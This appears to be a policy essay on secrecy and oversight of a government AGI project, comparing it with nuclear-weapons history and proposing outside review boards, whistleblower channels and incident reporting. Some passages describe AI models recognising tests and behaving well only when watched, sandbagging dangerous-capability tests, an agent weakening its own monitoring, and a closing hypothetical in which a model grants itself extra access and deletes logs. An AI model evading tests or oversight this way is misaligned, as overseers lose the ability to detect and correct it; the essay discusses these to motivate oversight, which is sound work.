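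Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, in the hands of people who believe it is safe. Even an obedient AI could help the few people controlling it seize power. He also doubts that secrecy would keep rivals from learning about the work. Officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but Soviet spies infiltrated it, and Kokotajlo remarks that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

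The weapons record supports Kokotajlo's claim about unheard objections. Robert Peurifoy's warnings about the SRAM-A missile went to a handful of officials, who could choose not to reply. But nothing in the record resembles a misaligned AI, so Kokotajlo's argument about misalignment is a forecast, and he says he is not confident in it.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how secrecy also distorted strategy. General Groves expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last. In 1944 and 1945, three senior figures in the atomic effort, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard, thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly quickly, but compartmentalization kept them from arguing the point properly. Groves could win arguments by pointing out what his opponents had not been allowed to see. He convinced President Truman that the monopoly would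 last, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Military planners lacked even basic facts. A January 1946 plan called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, to attack 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year, the United States had about seven bombs.

People without access to the secrets were no better informed than people with access. In an October 1947 survey, about 60 percent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity. Zaidi and Dafoe also concede that secrecy can help governments cooperate, because a hawkish public might punish a leader for a conciliatory offer.

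### The case for one

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government project in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. His first concern is theft. Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Aschenbrenner believes no private company could protect its weights from a full Chinese espionage effort. A government could vet the researchers, make them work in secure rooms and guard the data centers. If a less careful rival stole the model, the original developer's precautions would no longer protect anyone.

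This is a strong reason to keep weights secret, and Kokotajlo accepts it. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and he wants outside scientists to study those systems and criticize the safety case. He also wants to keep the weights from terrorists. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how much safety information to share and who should be in charge.

Aschenbrenner's other main argument concerns competition. Companies racing one another may skip precautions, whereas a single project with a lead could use part of that lead to solve safety problems. He imagines officials with ambiguous test results deciding whether to delay the next model by three months while China catches up. He would rather leave that decision to an established chain of command than to a chief executive. He does not want the project to keep secrets from Congress as the Manhattan Project did, and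 suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. He admits that the government might not be competent to run it.

Secrecy could also reduce the pressure from imitators. Competitors who hear of a breakthrough learn that it is possible and may pick up hints about how to achieve it. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for this reason, but changed his mind because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. If he is wrong, the case for secrecy is much stronger.

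Secrecy worked for the carbon measurements of 1940 and made sense for the encryption findings of 2026, but each was a specific result, and keeping a whole field secret is harder. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the leaks from the Manhattan Project and concluded that an AI project with similar security would still have rivals close behind it. A team that had counted on its lead and put off safety work until the last moment would then have little time to do it.

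Aschenbrenner expected the AI companies to merge and Congress to provide trillions of dollars. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that neither had happened by May 2026, although some of the forecast's deadlines run to 2027 or 2028. This does not show whether such a project would be safer than private development.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo moon program as a model because it was public and civilian. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power and make people distrust AI, and that knowledge of the technology has already spread too widely to contain. Their article is more about public trust and competition with China than about preventing accidents. Apollo had a fatal accident in 1967, when a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts.

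### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Common caveats are that AI is software, changes faster than nuclear technology, comes mostly from private companies and is hard to monitor. Governments also do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison can still show which policies are unlikely to work. But nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check how it would have gone with less secrecy.

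Some of the differences favor AI. Engineers can keep an exact copy of a model and run it again after an incident, whereas researchers could not rerun Hanford's iodine releases. An AI incident should therefore be easier to investigate than most accidents in the weapons record, provided that somebody saved the model and the logs of what it did. But every copy of a model has the same fault, much as every RBMK reactor had the same control rod design, and a developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

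AI faults may also be harder to find because a model, unlike a control rod, might behave differently depending on who is testing it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites evidence that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Such a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities or behave well only while people are checking.

Passing safety tests is much weaker evidence if a model can recognize the tests. If a faulty model misbehaves in one test out of 100, its chance of passing 300 tests in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so a clean result is fairly reassuring. But if it recognizes 95 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only one test out of 2,000, and its chance of passing all 300 rises to about 86 percent. The testers would then need roughly 6,000 tests to be as confident as before.

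AI models can be changed quickly, which makes them easier to repair but harder to review. Repairs to the old bomber weapons took years, while a developer can withdraw a model in a day and retrain it in weeks. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to a system can make an auditor's conclusions misleading "within days or weeks". A panel that took about six months, as the Drell panel did, might report on a model that was no longer in use.

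Widespread knowledge of AI makes secrets harder to keep, but it also means that competent critics exist. Soviet reactor designers had few such critics outside their own industry. Today many researchers outside the leading AI companies could examine a safety case, although a large government project might hire or draft many of them.

Commercial secrecy already creates part of the problem. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, perhaps to automate their own research, and might never release some of them. The America First Policy Institute has warned of an "undisclosed-models loophole" that could let a model escape government review under Executive Order 14409 because its developer has not released it.

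### Outside reviewers who can publish

Several proposals would let outsiders check a secret project without publishing its weights or dangerous methods. One is to give independent experts access to the secrets and let them publish their conclusions. This would provide the kind of independent review that Chernobyl's reactor design never received.

AI companies have already let an outside reviewer read safety information they withhold from the public. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) published a review and described how Anthropic's public report differed from the unredacted one. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, nine days before METR's review appeared online, so METR had to prepare a second review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*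 (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided nonpublic information and allowed METR more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. The lowest level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

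A developer can also decline to invite reviewers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not. In a classified project, officials would also control what reviewers could publish. Officials took more than eight years to release a censored copy of Bill Stevens's history of weapon safety.

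Reviewers also need tools of their own. OpenAI pledged $5 million in training, technical support and credits for government oversight bodies in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*. It also promised to help develop tools for examining the records behind AI-assisted decisions. That could be useful, but a reviewer who depended on OpenAI's software might find it harder to examine OpenAI's models.

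### A board that can say no

Sandia's engineers knew what was wrong with the bomber weapons but could not order the repairs. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to stop a government AGI project at set points. The project would need the board's approval before and after the main training run, before using a model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. At each point the technical teams would present a safety case, and the project could continue only if well over half the board agreed.

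She models the appointment of members on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise. That board also shows the value of permanent staff. When funding for fiscal year 2026 lapsed, DOE furloughed most of the federal employees in its nuclear weapons agency, while contractors continued nuclear operations. The board kept overseeing that work, according to its *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026).

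But presidents have let the safety board dwindle to one member, with little effect on the department it oversees. If an AI project needed the board's approval to proceed, empty seats would stop the project, and the president would have a reason to fill them. A president might instead appoint compliant members or ask Congress to remove the requirement in an emergency. Qualified members may also be hard to identify. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic AI risk.

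### Research centers as assessors

The AEC regulated its own plant at Rocky Flats. In October 2026 Mingyan Liu found a similar problem in the government's review of AI models, where the same official, the director of the NSA, sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu proposed using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

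These centers are more independent of companies than of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) says they depend on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with their sponsoring agency. That relationship gives them expertise and access, but it could make them reluctant to embarrass the sponsor. Sandia is also a federally funded research center, and its leaders softened a warning about the SRAM-A to preserve good relations. If the government built the model itself, the assessor might work for the same department as the developer.

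### Protection for people who object

A board or an assessor may never hear of a problem unless somebody inside can report it safely. At Hanford, staff knew about explosive waste tanks for years without telling their superiors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board now takes safety concerns directly from DOE employees, contractors and the public.

For an AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. When an employee raises a technical objection, a three-person panel considers it, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. She would also allow a representative to present the objection so that the employee could stay anonymous. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but keeping it stopped would require approval at increasingly senior levels. A saboteur could therefore interrupt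 the work, but only briefly.

Legal protection is a weak point. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints has called existing protections "untested" for such internal channels. Contractors are protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that is difficult to prove when experts disagree about the danger. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Even then, Kokotajlo expects that a president who had joined in the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor, and colleagues might shun one without a formal order.

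### Reporting incidents and publishing findings

The operators at Chernobyl did not know what had really happened at Leningrad in 1975. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a way to spread such lessons. Before releasing a model, a developer would explain in writing why the model did not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody. The developer would have to report the incident within 24 hours of discovering it. A government agency would investigate the cause and could make every relevant developer fix the same weakness.

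Ortega's proposal covers publicly released models, so Congress would have to extend it to secret ones. Rapid reporting on classified networks is possible. In 1959 the government set up CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that within a year cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But speed is of little use if reports go only to people who want the project to continue. Too many trivial reports could also make an important one easy to miss, and staff may stay silent if they expect punishment.

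Automatic publication would cover findings like the Army's report on the Dugway sheep, which nobody had to publish. Hastings-Woodhouse points to an existing rule for the Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The defense secretary must send the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year, and they become public within 60 days, except for parts that could threaten national security.

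Officials could use that exception to withhold almost everything, as they did with the 30 records on the AI framework. Separating the material in advance would make this harder. In August 2026 five Democratic senators asked how the government would judge AI models and whether independent experts would take part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The Drell panel had divided its report the same way.

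Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* suggests keeping the test tasks secret but publishing the abilities that trigger a review. Export rules for computer hardware already use public limits of this kind, such as processor speed. Someone outside the project would still need the power to overrule excessive redactions. Otherwise, the developer could decide how much of its own failure to reveal.

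### A hypothetical: a model that deceives its testers

In a hypothetical case, a classified project trains a model to find weaknesses in government software. During training, the model learns that testers reject versions that give themselves extra access to computers, so it stays within its permissions whenever it recognizes a test. On long jobs in ordinary use, it sometimes grants itself more access and deletes the record. An OpenAI agent weakened its own monitoring in 2026, so the scenario is plausible, although that agent may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

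In a project without an outside board, an engineer notices that two logs don't match and tells her supervisor. Her clearance does not allow her to discuss it outside the project. The supervisor, under pressure to deliver the model, asks the original testers to investigate. They repeat their usual tests, the model passes, and they blame a faulty log, much as the staff at the Siberian Chemical Combine dismissed a real radiation alarm in 1961. Another secret team using a copy of the model on a different network never hears about the problem.

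The engineers might still try to fix the model by training it on the few bad examples they have found. If it then passes the next tests, they cannot tell whether it has stopped taking extra access or has become better at hiding it. Since the mistake is unknown outside the project, nobody has to answer for it.

With an outside board, the engineer still has to notice the mismatch, but she can report it to the board's staff without her supervisor's permission. The staff have a saved copy of the model and separate logs that the model could not alter. They rerun the job in which the records disagreed, using the same files and tools, rather than repeating the usual tests. The model takes the extra access again, and this time the staff have a complete record of it.

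The board then warns the other team and refuses to let either team give the model wider permissions. To win approval, the developers must explain the cause and show that the model passes new tests they have not seen or used in training. In a short public account within 60 days, the board discloses that a government model evaded its safety tests, how many networks used it, and whether it did any damage. The board withholds the networks' names and the software weaknesses the model found. Congress can ask who approved the model and why the first tests missed the fault.

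The board could fail if the separate logs did not exist, or if the president ordered the work to continue because a rival was close behind. The hardest problem would be technical, because if the model recognized the recreated job as a test, it would behave well again and the board's staff could mistakenly clear it.
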